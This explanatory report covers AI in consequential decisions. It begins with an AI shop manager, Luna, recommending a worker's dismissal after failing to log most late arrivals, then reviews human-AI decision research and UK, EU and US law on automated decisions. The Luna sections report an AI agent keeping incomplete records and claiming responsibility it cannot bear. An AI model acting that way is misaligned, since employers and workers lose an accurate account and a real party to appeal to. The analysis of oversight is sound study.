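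Barmann suspects that the humans led Luna to its decision, and describes the shop as a marketing tool for Andon Labs. On this view, people fired the worker, and the AI's involvement shielded them from blame or at least made a better story. Andon Labs' actions fit this view. After Luna proposed a warning, a member of staff supplied a fact that pointed towards dismissal, and the company went ahead once Luna proposed dismissal. But the staff member may just have been filling a gap in Luna's records, and an employer that only wanted to get rid of such an unreliable worker could have done so weeks earlier without consulting Luna.

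A third possibility is that they made the decision jointly and nobody took responsibility for it. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other co-founder, said the company would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical, and that this one was neither because the policy was clear. Whether a decision is illegal or unethical is a narrower question than whether the worker should lose the job. Luna answered the wider question, but it relied on what a human had told it about the warnings. Both could have done their part carefully without anyone asking whether a worker who had so often heard "no worries" should first get one unmistakable warning.

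The strongest of the three readings is that humans fired the worker. Andon Labs had the formal authority as the employer, and it had most of the real authority because it chose when to raise the matter and supplied the fact that changed the recommendation. It had shown over the May shifts that it could overrule Luna, so letting the dismissal go ahead was also a choice. The third reading is right that the decision had no visible owner. A staff member prompted Luna and a team reviewed its recommendation, but it is unclear from the accounts who made the decision. Luna had claimed responsibility for the outcomes in its April post, saying that if the shop failed, "it's my failure". An AI agent cannot answer for a dismissal in the way an employer can, so that claim gave the worker nobody to appeal to.

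### Would a human manager have acted sooner?

Petersson told the business magazine Inc., whose report The Star carried, that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". A human probably would have acted earlier, since a manager who found the shop locked would not have needed to search a handbook. But the policy called for a warning after the third late arrival. A worker who received one in the first month might have started arriving on time, so Luna's leniency may have been worse for the worker than an early reprimand.

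The people at Andon Labs waited too. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Petersson said the company had designed its oversight to let Luna show what it could do instead of steering it as it went. The delay therefore shows how long Luna would go without acting while its overseers deliberately held back. It is weaker evidence of what would happen under an owner who cares whether the shop opens on time.

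It is also unclear whether leniency caused much of the shop's losses, although Petersson has suggested it did. Ynetnews reports that the balance fell by $38,800, from $100,000 to $61,200. The Hustle puts the rent at $7,500 a month, so five months' rent alone would come to $37,500. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on sale.

A colleague of the dismissed worker was not much troubled by the firing. He told Pirate Wires that this was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He described the former colleague as unreliable and strange to work with, and worried more about Luna's failure to make money. Ynetnews reports much harsher views from employees who found working for an AI "nauseating" and "disgusting", but doesn't identify them. The colleague's account is easier to assess because Pirate Wires met him in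 the shop. Still, he was one part-time employee, and his job was easy partly because of the same inattention that let the lateness continue.

Luna was less cautious about finding a replacement. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and whose CV was muddled. Huxiu reports that in 21 simulated tests, two-thirds of the AI models took the muddled CV as a sign of long experience.

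### What carries over to an ordinary small business

One dismissal cannot show how often AI agents recommend firing people, or how often employers agree. The 26 approved requests for time off are better evidence of a habit. If the two agents tended to refuse one request in nine, the chance of 26 approvals in a row would have been under 5%. This calculation assumes the requests were independent, but they came from a handful of people who may have learned that the answer was always yes.

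The habit may not last either. The Star reported that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, while The Next Web reported Sonnet 4.6. In December 2026 a photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed a screen in the shop that named the model as Claude Fable 5.2. In Andon Labs' replay, weaker models hesitated more over the dismissal than advanced ones. Petersson also warned that companies are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". An upgrade could make a shop's AI manager stricter even if its name and handbook stayed the same.

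The published facts come largely from Andon Labs, which employed the worker, ran the experiment and gains from the attention. Neither The Star nor The Next Web quotes the dismissed worker. The staff knew their manager was an AI, and the worker may have been testing what the AI would allow. Few small businesses would give an agent this much power, and fewer would leave a shop locked for an hour to see how the agent responded.

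However, the exchange that led to the dismissal could happen in almost any office, because it needs only a chatbot and someone to supply the facts. Suppose the director of the housing charity asks the chatbot what to do about a receptionist who is often late, and it suggests a written warning. The director, misremembering an informal remark as a written warning, replies that the receptionist has already had one, and the chatbot drafts a dismissal letter. At Andon Labs a team reviewed the recommendation before acting on it, but at the charity the director who made the mistake would also sign the letter.

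## Should people keep the decision when the AI may be more accurate?

In that example, the director introduced the error and the chatbot only built on it. People misremember, get tired and have favourites, and a tenant who wrongly misses out on a hardship grant goes without the money whether a person or an AI made the mistake. A rule that a person must always decide could therefore lead to worse decisions for those affected.

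### The case for letting the tool decide

Some of the best evidence comes from US courts, where judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges with an algorithm trained on past cases. The algorithm predicted each defendant's risk of misconduct, which mostly meant failing to appear in court. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more misconduct.

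Part of the advantage was consistency. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also outperformed them, presumably because it followed their usual practice without varying from day to day. Tenants' outcomes similarly depend on luck if the office manager is generous on Mondays and strict on Fridays.

Giving people the final decision can also lose much of the benefit of a good tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that used job tests to recruit low-skilled service workers. Managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendation made worse hires on average. People may also fail to intervene where it would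 help most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

Letting the AI decide would also save time. An office manager who no longer had to read twelve applications a week could spend the afternoon on tenants' other problems, and the tenants would not have to wait until Friday for their money.

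This argument is serious, but it depends on tools that most small organisations don't have. The bail algorithm learned from many past cases to predict one defined outcome. The charity's chatbot has no record of which grants helped anyone, and it may score the same application differently on different days. Purpose-built tools can also perform poorly. *Man and machine* describes a risk-assessment tool, already in use, that made more errors than judges working alone and was needlessly harsh in setting cash bail. In the first randomised trial of such a tool in court, with 1,891 cases, judges followed its advice about 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it.

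### What happens when people and AI work together

Most organisations would have the AI advise and a person decide. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of those experiments used AI that predates today's large language models, often simple classifiers.

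The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations, so +0.5 means the average combined performance was half a standard deviation better.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
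| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

For a small office, whether people or the AI are better at the task matters more than the average result. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone where people were stronger (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger (−0.54). Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that used the same kind of interface. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

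If an AI is known to be more accurate and accuracy is all that matters, giving a human the final say will probably make decisions worse. But even researchers seldom find out which is better. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis came with a measurement of the AI working alone. Comparing the human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored higher alone is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher score partly reflects luck. On the other hand, the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its models are already out of date. If newer models are stronger, human involvement will now reduce accuracy on more tasks.

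Vaccaro and colleagues found better combined results in experiments where people and AI did different parts of the work. They treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

### Two trials with real consequences

The largest recent trial divided the work between AI and radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 106,000 Swedish women were randomly assigned to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI estimated the risk in each scan, sent the scan to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. According to ICT&health's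 *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier results from the trial showed that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Both sides can cite this trial. The AI took over the decision of how much human attention each scan received, and patients did better, but at least one radiologist still read every scan. The trial shows that adding AI improved on radiologists working alone. Because no group had its scans read only by AI, it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on what the AI would have achieved by itself.

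AI support does not always help radiologists. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used 758 scans, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, the share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of cancer-free scans they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. The AI was set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and a tool that works well in one setting can shift the mix of mistakes in another.

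Unlike charity workers, doctors who screen for cancer eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed. A child-protection trial is closer to charity work. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a US county where teams of about five social workers have only minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. In a sample of 4,681, the researchers randomly chose the cases for which teams could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20. The score estimated the risk that a child would later go into foster care, and workers were free to ignore it.

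Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in the group with the tool, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The workers did not simply follow the scores, and families with high scores were no more likely to get a visit. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool saved workers from searching through a family's history, so they talked more about what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool also did better than the tool would have done alone, but they had to simulate this comparison because letting the tool decide alone was legally and practically impossible.

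This is the best evidence here for advisory use. It also shows why the bail findings don't settle whether people should keep the decision, because these workers knew things about the current allegation that the score left out. A small charity has the same kind of knowledge about its clients but rarely has five people free to discuss each case.

### Who answers for the outcome

Someone has to be accountable for a decision however accurate the AI is, and a chatbot can't pay compensation or lose its job. This requires a named person, but that person could be accountable for choosing the tool and setting its limits without deciding each case. For example, a director who lets software pay grants is still responsible for every grant it pays.

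Requiring human approval can even misplace responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the person nearest the automated system takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading and shut off pumps they needed. Managers had ignored recurring faults for weeks, yet the press blamed human error.

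The German loan officers who had to defend rejections they could not override were in much the same position, as is an office manager who gets a ranked list late on a Friday and has to answer for it on Monday.

Elish objects to blaming people who lack control, and one reply is to give them control. Unlike the operators, who could not see the water level, the office manager can open the file. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier work that sets four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, being in a fit state to act, and the motivation to do the job well. Their own workshops show how easily an organisation can fail to meet these requirements. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to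 check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that oversight of this sort can usually work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such policies assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack, and so legitimise flawed tools. An agency can adopt a poor system, assign a person to oversee it and call the result safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. Green has also stressed working conditions, and in Hindi (2025) he describes overseers as "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

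Green wants agencies to justify using the tool at all, and to show that the planned oversight works, before they rely on either. He does not want to remove people from these decisions. The child-protection trial suggests that he is too pessimistic about people who have information of their own and freedom to use it. But his approach of justifying the tool first suits a small organisation well. If the charity's director would not trust the recruitment software to rank applicants, the promise that a human will check its rankings is a poor reason to switch it on.

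### Whether the person affected can argue back

A tenant who has lost a grant can ring the office manager and explain that the savings on the bank statement paid for a funeral. Software could also recalculate using the new fact, but the tenant may not know which fact affected the decision, and appealing to the same tool won't help someone who thinks the criteria are wrong.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) objects that the debate about human oversight focuses on the wrong person. Researchers ask whether a judge, caseworker or recruiter exercises sound judgement with an AI's help, but less often whether the person affected can understand the decision, question it and influence its terms. Research on recourse, meaning ways for people to reverse an automated decision, comes closer, but Ji argues that it starts too late because it takes the goal as fixed.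 A tenant can learn from it how to meet the fund's criteria, but not whether those criteria suit the tenant's life. The problem is worst where a decision can't be undone and the person has little money or support to absorb a mistake.

Ji's account of recourse shows that the affected person is not entirely missing from the literature. The argument is also conceptual, and its main examples are people choosing a career or a future, which is quite different from deciding on a £40 grant. It does not show that a human must decide, since a director who never returns calls leaves the tenant as powerless as any software would. But it does provide a better test of oversight than asking who clicked "approve". The test is whether the tenant could find out why the charity refused and reach someone able to change the answer.

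In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) proposes that when work is delegated to AI agents, every consequential choice should come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that someone else can test. This would help because "We would have paid if your savings were under £1,000" gives the tenant something to dispute, while "We considered your application carefully" does not, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

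### Mercy, fairness and facts nobody recorded

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues for individual judgement where highly relevant information, including morally relevant information, is not readily available to train an algorithm. Some of this information is easy to add. If the charity never refuses a family with a baby in winter, the office manager can add that rule to the chatbot's criteria, and the chatbot may then apply it more reliably than a tired person would. Reasons for mercy are harder to write down because they are often circumstances nobody thought to list, such as a tenant missing the deadline while caring for a dying parent.

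People sometimes make good use of information that an algorithm lacks. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a randomised study at Georgia State University in which about two-thirds of college advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm did not have. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), also about college advising, found suggestive evidence that advisers' discretion helped students do better, but could not confirm it.

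The same freedom also lets people act on prejudice. *Discretion in the Loop* cites a Kentucky programme in which judges overrode low risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. According to *Man and machine*, the 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. With only 62 judges, this evidence is tentative, but it suggests that having extra information isn't enough, and that a charity should ask which extra facts its staff act on. An adviser's memory of a damp bedroom is a good reason to depart from the chatbot's ranking, but a tenant's manner on the phone usually isn't.

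### Mistakes that repeat

If the chatbot treats a backdated benefit payment as savings, it may refuse every tenant who has had one, and each refusal will look reasonable on its own. Three people assessing applications would probably disagree about such payments, and their disagreement would alert someone to the problem.

But people repeat mistakes too. Lumbroso describes felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from the risk scores in a racial pattern, even among defendants with identical scores, and this became visible only in a later statistical study. Once someone finds an error in the chatbot's instructions, the charity can correct it and rerun the old applications, but it has no similar way to correct for the moods a person was in when making past decisions.

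A person who checks each case separately may also miss an error that the AI repeats, because finding it requires comparing cases. In an experiment by EU Policy Lab (2025), personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from an AI that was not programmed for fairness as from one that was.

People make different mistakes from an AI tool, while a second AI tool may repeat many of the first one's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of three people got 62.5% of a set of AI-safety judgements right and a current model got 65.3%, but they were often right on different items. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, against 0.60 between two AI models, where 1 would mean always failing on the same items. Asking a second chatbot to check the first is therefore likely to be a weaker safeguard than asking a colleague.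 Knowing perfectly whom to trust on each item would have added more than ten points, but the methods the researchers tried for choosing between the answers added little.

### When to let the tool decide

None of these arguments settles every case, so whether people should keep a decision depends on the kind of decision it is. Green's tests include how much discretion the decision needs, what is at stake and whether anyone can measure the outcome. The table adds whether the decision can be reversed, how many such decisions there are and whether there is a working way to appeal, and applies the conditions to two decisions at the charity.

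| Condition | Favours the tool when | Small hardship grant | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The organisation can quickly undo a mistake | Mostly: it can pay a few days late | Rarely: the job and income have gone |
| Stakes | A mistake does little harm | Depends on the tenant | High |
| Volume | Many similar cases arise | About 600 a year | Perhaps one in several years |
| Measurable outcomes | Someone can learn which decisions were right | Partly: eligibility is easier to check than need | Hardly ever |
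| Working appeal | Someone with power to change the result will listen | Possible the same day | Usually comes after the harm |

Measurement is the condition that organisations are most likely to think they meet when they don't. *Man and machine* points out that bail researchers can see whether released defendants offend, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Similarly, the charity may hear how a grant helped but will seldom hear from the tenants it refused. Feedback also matters for the people using the tools. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that people and AI got better combined results when participants learned how their decisions had turned out.

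An organisation needs many cases to tell whether the AI or the person is more accurate. Suppose a charity's chatbot is right on 90% of grant applications and its office manager on 85%. If both judged the same applications and their mistakes were unrelated, the charity would need about 690 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At twelve a week, that would take about 13 months, and someone would have to establish the right answer for each application.

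A charity could still reasonably let the tool decide small grants, within the safeguards the law requires. The best candidate is a fixed £40 payment for anyone who meets clear criteria, from a fund with enough money for all of them. The tool could approve the straightforward applications, since a wrong approval would cost the charity £40. The office manager would read every application the tool marked for refusal, because a wrong refusal could leave a tenant without help.

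The arrangement fails when the fund can't pay everyone who qualifies, because each approval then uses money that another tenant might need more. The office manager should make those decisions, using the chatbot's comparison as advice.

A dismissal meets none of the five conditions. The charity will never have enough cases to know whether the chatbot judges them better than the director, and even good results from a large employer would not show how it handles a fourteen-person office where half the relevant facts are not written down. The director should make the decision, after hearing from the worker directly. The chatbot can help by setting out the attendance record, provided the director checks it against the rota, since Andon Market's AI manager failed to log most of the late arrivals.

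## What does the law ask of the person who decides?

UK data-protection law generally lets software make consequential decisions, provided that the organisation gives the people affected a right to challenge the result. The organisation can instead have a person take a real part in each decision. The danger for a small organisation is that it believes its staff decide when the software does, and so never offers people the rights it owes them.

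Until 5 February 2026, the UK GDPR, the country's main data-protection law, mostly prohibited significant decisions by software alone. On that date, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the rule with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which do not cover earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

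### Three questions in UK law

The articles apply only if the system is making a decision about a person, and that decision is both significant and solely automated.

The ICO reads "decision" broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. In one of its examples, which will be familiar to a housing charity's clients, a lettings platform analyses a person's letting history, ratings from past landlords and payment behaviour, then automatically allows or prevents the lease. This counts as a decision because the system itself makes the judgement about the person.

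A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. A public body's refusal of housing support has a legal effect, and rejecting a job applicant usually has a similarly significant one. Nearly all of the charity's consequential decisions will qualify.

Under the new Article 22A, in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision can meet this definition even if a person clicked "approve". Under the same article, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's reliability, behaviour or similar traits. Profiling matters because a reviewer may be unable to check its results.

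These articles are binding, but the regulator's detailed guidance on interpreting them is still a draft. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and the final version had not been published by mid-November. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced that a new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, although it still uses the old initials.

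The regulator must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, under regulations in force since 12 May. *Automated decision-making* (Burges Salmon, 2026), a law firm's commentary, expected the code before the end of the year. That now looks unlikely, because the regulator was still collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement. A small organisation can sensibly work to the draft for now but should expect details to change.

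### Five conditions for the person who decides

The ICO's draft lists five things a person should do or have for their involvement to be meaningful. The examples of failure below come from the invented charity.

| Condition | How the charity could fail it |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | The office manager opens the files after the refusals have gone out |
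| Be able to influence the outcome | The software sends its own result whatever the office manager enters |
| Have the discretion and authority to change the decision | The receptionist checks the shortlist but has no say over recruitment |
| Have suitable training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The director doesn't know that the software orders candidates by score |
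| Take into account the relevant data and factors | The casework manager reads a summary that leaves out the landlord's notice |

In a small office, the person who can operate the software may not be the person with authority to decide. The receptionist can change any setting in the recruitment software but has no authority to choose whom to hire, while the director has that authority but might not know how to override a rejection. Neither of them alone would satisfy the draft.

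The training condition is the hardest to interpret. Nobody at the charity can explain how a general chatbot works internally, so a strict reading of "logic" would rule out every chatbot. The ICO probably doesn't intend this, since its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) leaves the word out of a nearly identical list for people who review decisions after a complaint. A reasonable aim is for the office manager to know what information and instructions the chatbot received and which mistakes it tends to make.

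None of the conditions sets a minimum time per case or requires the person to disagree with the tool now and then. That is sensible, because a person should often agree with a good tool. But someone could meet all the conditions, and so be able to correct the tool, yet still follow bad advice. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the participants who copied biased shortlists had full discretion over whom to pick.

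The draft gives an example of what the ICO counts as meaningful human involvement. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the personnel manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning.

This is an easy case because the flag only applies a threshold that somebody chose in advance, much like the rule about payment cards. Software that predicted which employees would become unreliable would be a harder case. The example also leaves open what information the manager has to consider. Suppose the charity's director has agreed that the receptionist may start late after hospital appointments. The warning would then be wrong even though the clocking-in data was accurate. The fifth condition covers relevant factors as well as data, so the director should consider the agreement too.

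UK law did not govern the dismissal at Andon Market, which is in California, but the same conditions help in judging how much the humans contributed to it. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation before acting on it and could have rejected it. They also built the experiment around Luna, so they presumably knew its limitations. It is unclear whether they met the condition on relevant data and factors, because the published accounts do not show whether the reviewers read Luna's "no worries" replies or checked for a formal written warning. The dismissal would probably still count as a decision with human involvement. The applicants whom Luna turned down had a stronger complaint, since Luna may have rejected them without human involvement. Applying the UK test here does not show whether anyone broke California law.

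### Why spot checks and late reviews fail

The ICO expects the person to meet the conditions for every decision they make about someone. Suppose the director opens every tenth application among the 80 that the recruitment software marked red, finds nothing wrong with the marking and rejects all 80. The director has taken part in only eight decisions, and the software has made the other 72 alone. The charity has not told those 72 applicants about their rights under Article 22C.

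Sampling is still a good way to find out whether the software works, but a decision about one applicant doesn't count as a decision about another.

The timing of the review matters as much as its thoroughness, because the draft requires human involvement before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Suppose the software emails the 80 rejections overnight, and the director reads every file the next morning, ready to reinstate anyone who deserves an interview. The director reads far more than many of the employers in the ICO's recruitment study did, but all 80 decisions remain solely automated because the emails went out first. The charity could solve the problem by holding back the emails until the director has finished.

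Reading the files after the decision may still count as human intervention, which people have a right to when software has made a decision alone. The ICO distinguishes this from human involvement, which helps to determine whether software made the decision alone.

| | Human involvement | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before the decision takes effect | After the person learns of the decision |
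| Who starts it | The organisation, in every case | The person affected, by asking |
| Effect in law | The decision is not solely automated | The decision was automated, but someone reviews it and can change it |

The director's morning of reading doesn't fully satisfy the right to human intervention either, because no applicant asked for it or had the chance to add anything. Under the draft, the reviewer must consider both the information the software used and any new evidence the person provides.

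### What the charity owes people if software decides

Article 22C requires an organisation that automates a significant decision to give the person affected information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result. The organisation must act on a request within a month, or within three months if the case is complex and the organisation explains the delay. The four articles contain no exemption for small organisations, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) confirms that its guidance covers tools bought from outside suppliers.

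The information has to concern the particular case, so a privacy notice explaining that the charity uses scoring software would not be enough. A tenant who loses a grant should learn which factors counted, whether the tool profiled them and how to challenge the outcome. The ICO also says that organisations should use a system with an audit trail of the main points behind each decision. A chatbot is poorly suited to this because the reason it writes for a score when asked may not describe what produced the score, and the office manager has no easy way to find out.

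These duties can use up the time that automation saves. Reading the 80 red applications would have taken the director six hours and forty minutes. Suppose the charity instead lets the software reject them, spends three minutes explaining each rejection, and then gets eight requests for review that take twenty minutes each. The total is the same. These figures are invented. Software could draft the explanations, but someone would have to be able to verify them. A company with 10,000 applicants can spread the cost of a proper system across them, but a charity that hires twice a year will often find it cheaper to read the files.

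Sometimes the charity is not allowed to automate the decision at all. Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions based even partly on special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. To automate such a decision, the charity would need either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Hardship applications often contain this kind of data, because tenants mention a disability, depression or a hospital stay to explain why they need the money.

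An automatic £40 payment for everyone who meets clear criteria is therefore safest if the form collects only facts such as income, savings and address. If tenants can also describe their circumstances, the chatbot will process health information even if nobody intended it to. Asking for consent is a weak solution, because someone who can't afford heating may not feel free to refuse.

Article 22B also prohibits automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis for using personal data for certain pre-approved purposes, such as safeguarding vulnerable people. If the charity relies on that basis when deciding whether to report a concern about a client, a person must make the decision.

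If a member of staff takes a meaningful part in the decision, the four safeguards and the restrictions in Article 22B don't apply to the charity. It must still follow the rest of data-protection law, such as telling people how it uses their information and giving them copies on request. The ICO wrote its detailed guidance for data protection officers, compliance professionals and technical leads, none of whom the charity employs. More suitable help may follow, as the regulator plans a resource to help smaller firms check off-the-shelf AI tools before they buy them, according to Linkomies in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*.

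### The European Union

A similar charity in Dublin would face the stricter rule that the UK has given up. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable protections, or based on the person's explicit consent. So the Dublin charity could automate refusals from its hardship fund only if an exception applied, even if the applications contained no health information.

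Involving a person only as a formality does not avoid the rule there either. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, notes that it also matters under European guidelines whether human intervention is meaningful or "just a token gesture".

The EU's highest court went further in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely someone is to repay a debt. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA would give her only general information about how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

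The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the borrower's legal protection, because the agency could say that it hadn't decided anything and the lender could say that a person had, even if that person didn't know how the score was produced. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

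The SCHUFA ruling supports treating a tool's output as decisive when nobody weighs the case behind it, but the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The ruling also does not let the user of a score pass responsibility to its supplier. SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, whereas a supplier of recruitment software usually handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf, so the employer would normally be responsible for the result. UK courts may take the ruling into account but need not follow it, because it came after Brexit.

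Regulators enforce Article 22. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of the EU's data-protection regulators, reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in October 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some accounts whose ratings stayed low. Uber has since stopped the practice and has appealed. A firm of fourteen can infer little about its own exposure from a fine that large, but the case began with complaints from only 171 drivers.

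The EDPB announced in November that its 2027 joint enforcement action will cover automated tools for screening job candidates. National regulators can choose whether to take part. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments and the European Parliament are about to negotiate changes to the GDPR. Until they agree, the current Article 22 applies.

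The EU's AI Act will add duties for organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and judging whether people can repay credit. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the start of the duties for such uses to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

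Under the AI Act, an employer using a high-risk recruitment system will have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell candidates that it uses the system, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This oversight duty resembles the UK's conditions, but it applies because the system is high-risk, even if a person makes every decision. In the UK, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the special rules.

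A firm of fourteen people has no general exemption from these duties, although the Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies. Most private firms do not have to formally assess how the system affects fundamental rights, but a housing charity might, because the requirement also covers private bodies that provide public services.

An organisation can take on the much heavier duties of a supplier if it changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk. Lawyers could argue over whether an employer does this just by pasting CVs into a chatbot and asking for a ranking. A small employer can avoid the argument by using the chatbot only for other work.

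Individual countries add their own rules. In Spain, for example, Royal Decree 723/2026 requires employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms, and firms have 30 working days to answer requests from existing workers, according to Rijo (2026), *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*.

### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so an organisation's duties depend heavily on where it is. Even Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on employment discrimination, applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, and the charity has 14. State and city rules often cover smaller employers. The table shows whether and how the main ones on AI would apply to an employer of the charity's size.

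| Rule | Does it cover an employer of fourteen? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's civil-rights rules on automated systems, from October 2025 | Yes, from five employees, with an exception for religious non-profits | Avoid discriminatory use and keep records for four years |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions, for existing uses from January 2027 | Rarely: they cover larger businesses and heavy traders in personal data | Give notice, explain the decision on request, and offer an opt-out or a human appeal |
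| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Partly: firms with fewer than 50 staff can avoid some duties | Give notice, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal |
| Illinois' Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026 | Yes, from one employee | Avoid discriminatory use and tell workers about AI in employment decisions |
| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Yes, with no minimum size | Get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates |

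California's privacy rules come closest to the UK test. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To keep a decision outside them, a person has to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. Most small organisations won't have to apply this definition, because the rules cover businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, trade or share the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. The rules generally don't cover non-profits.

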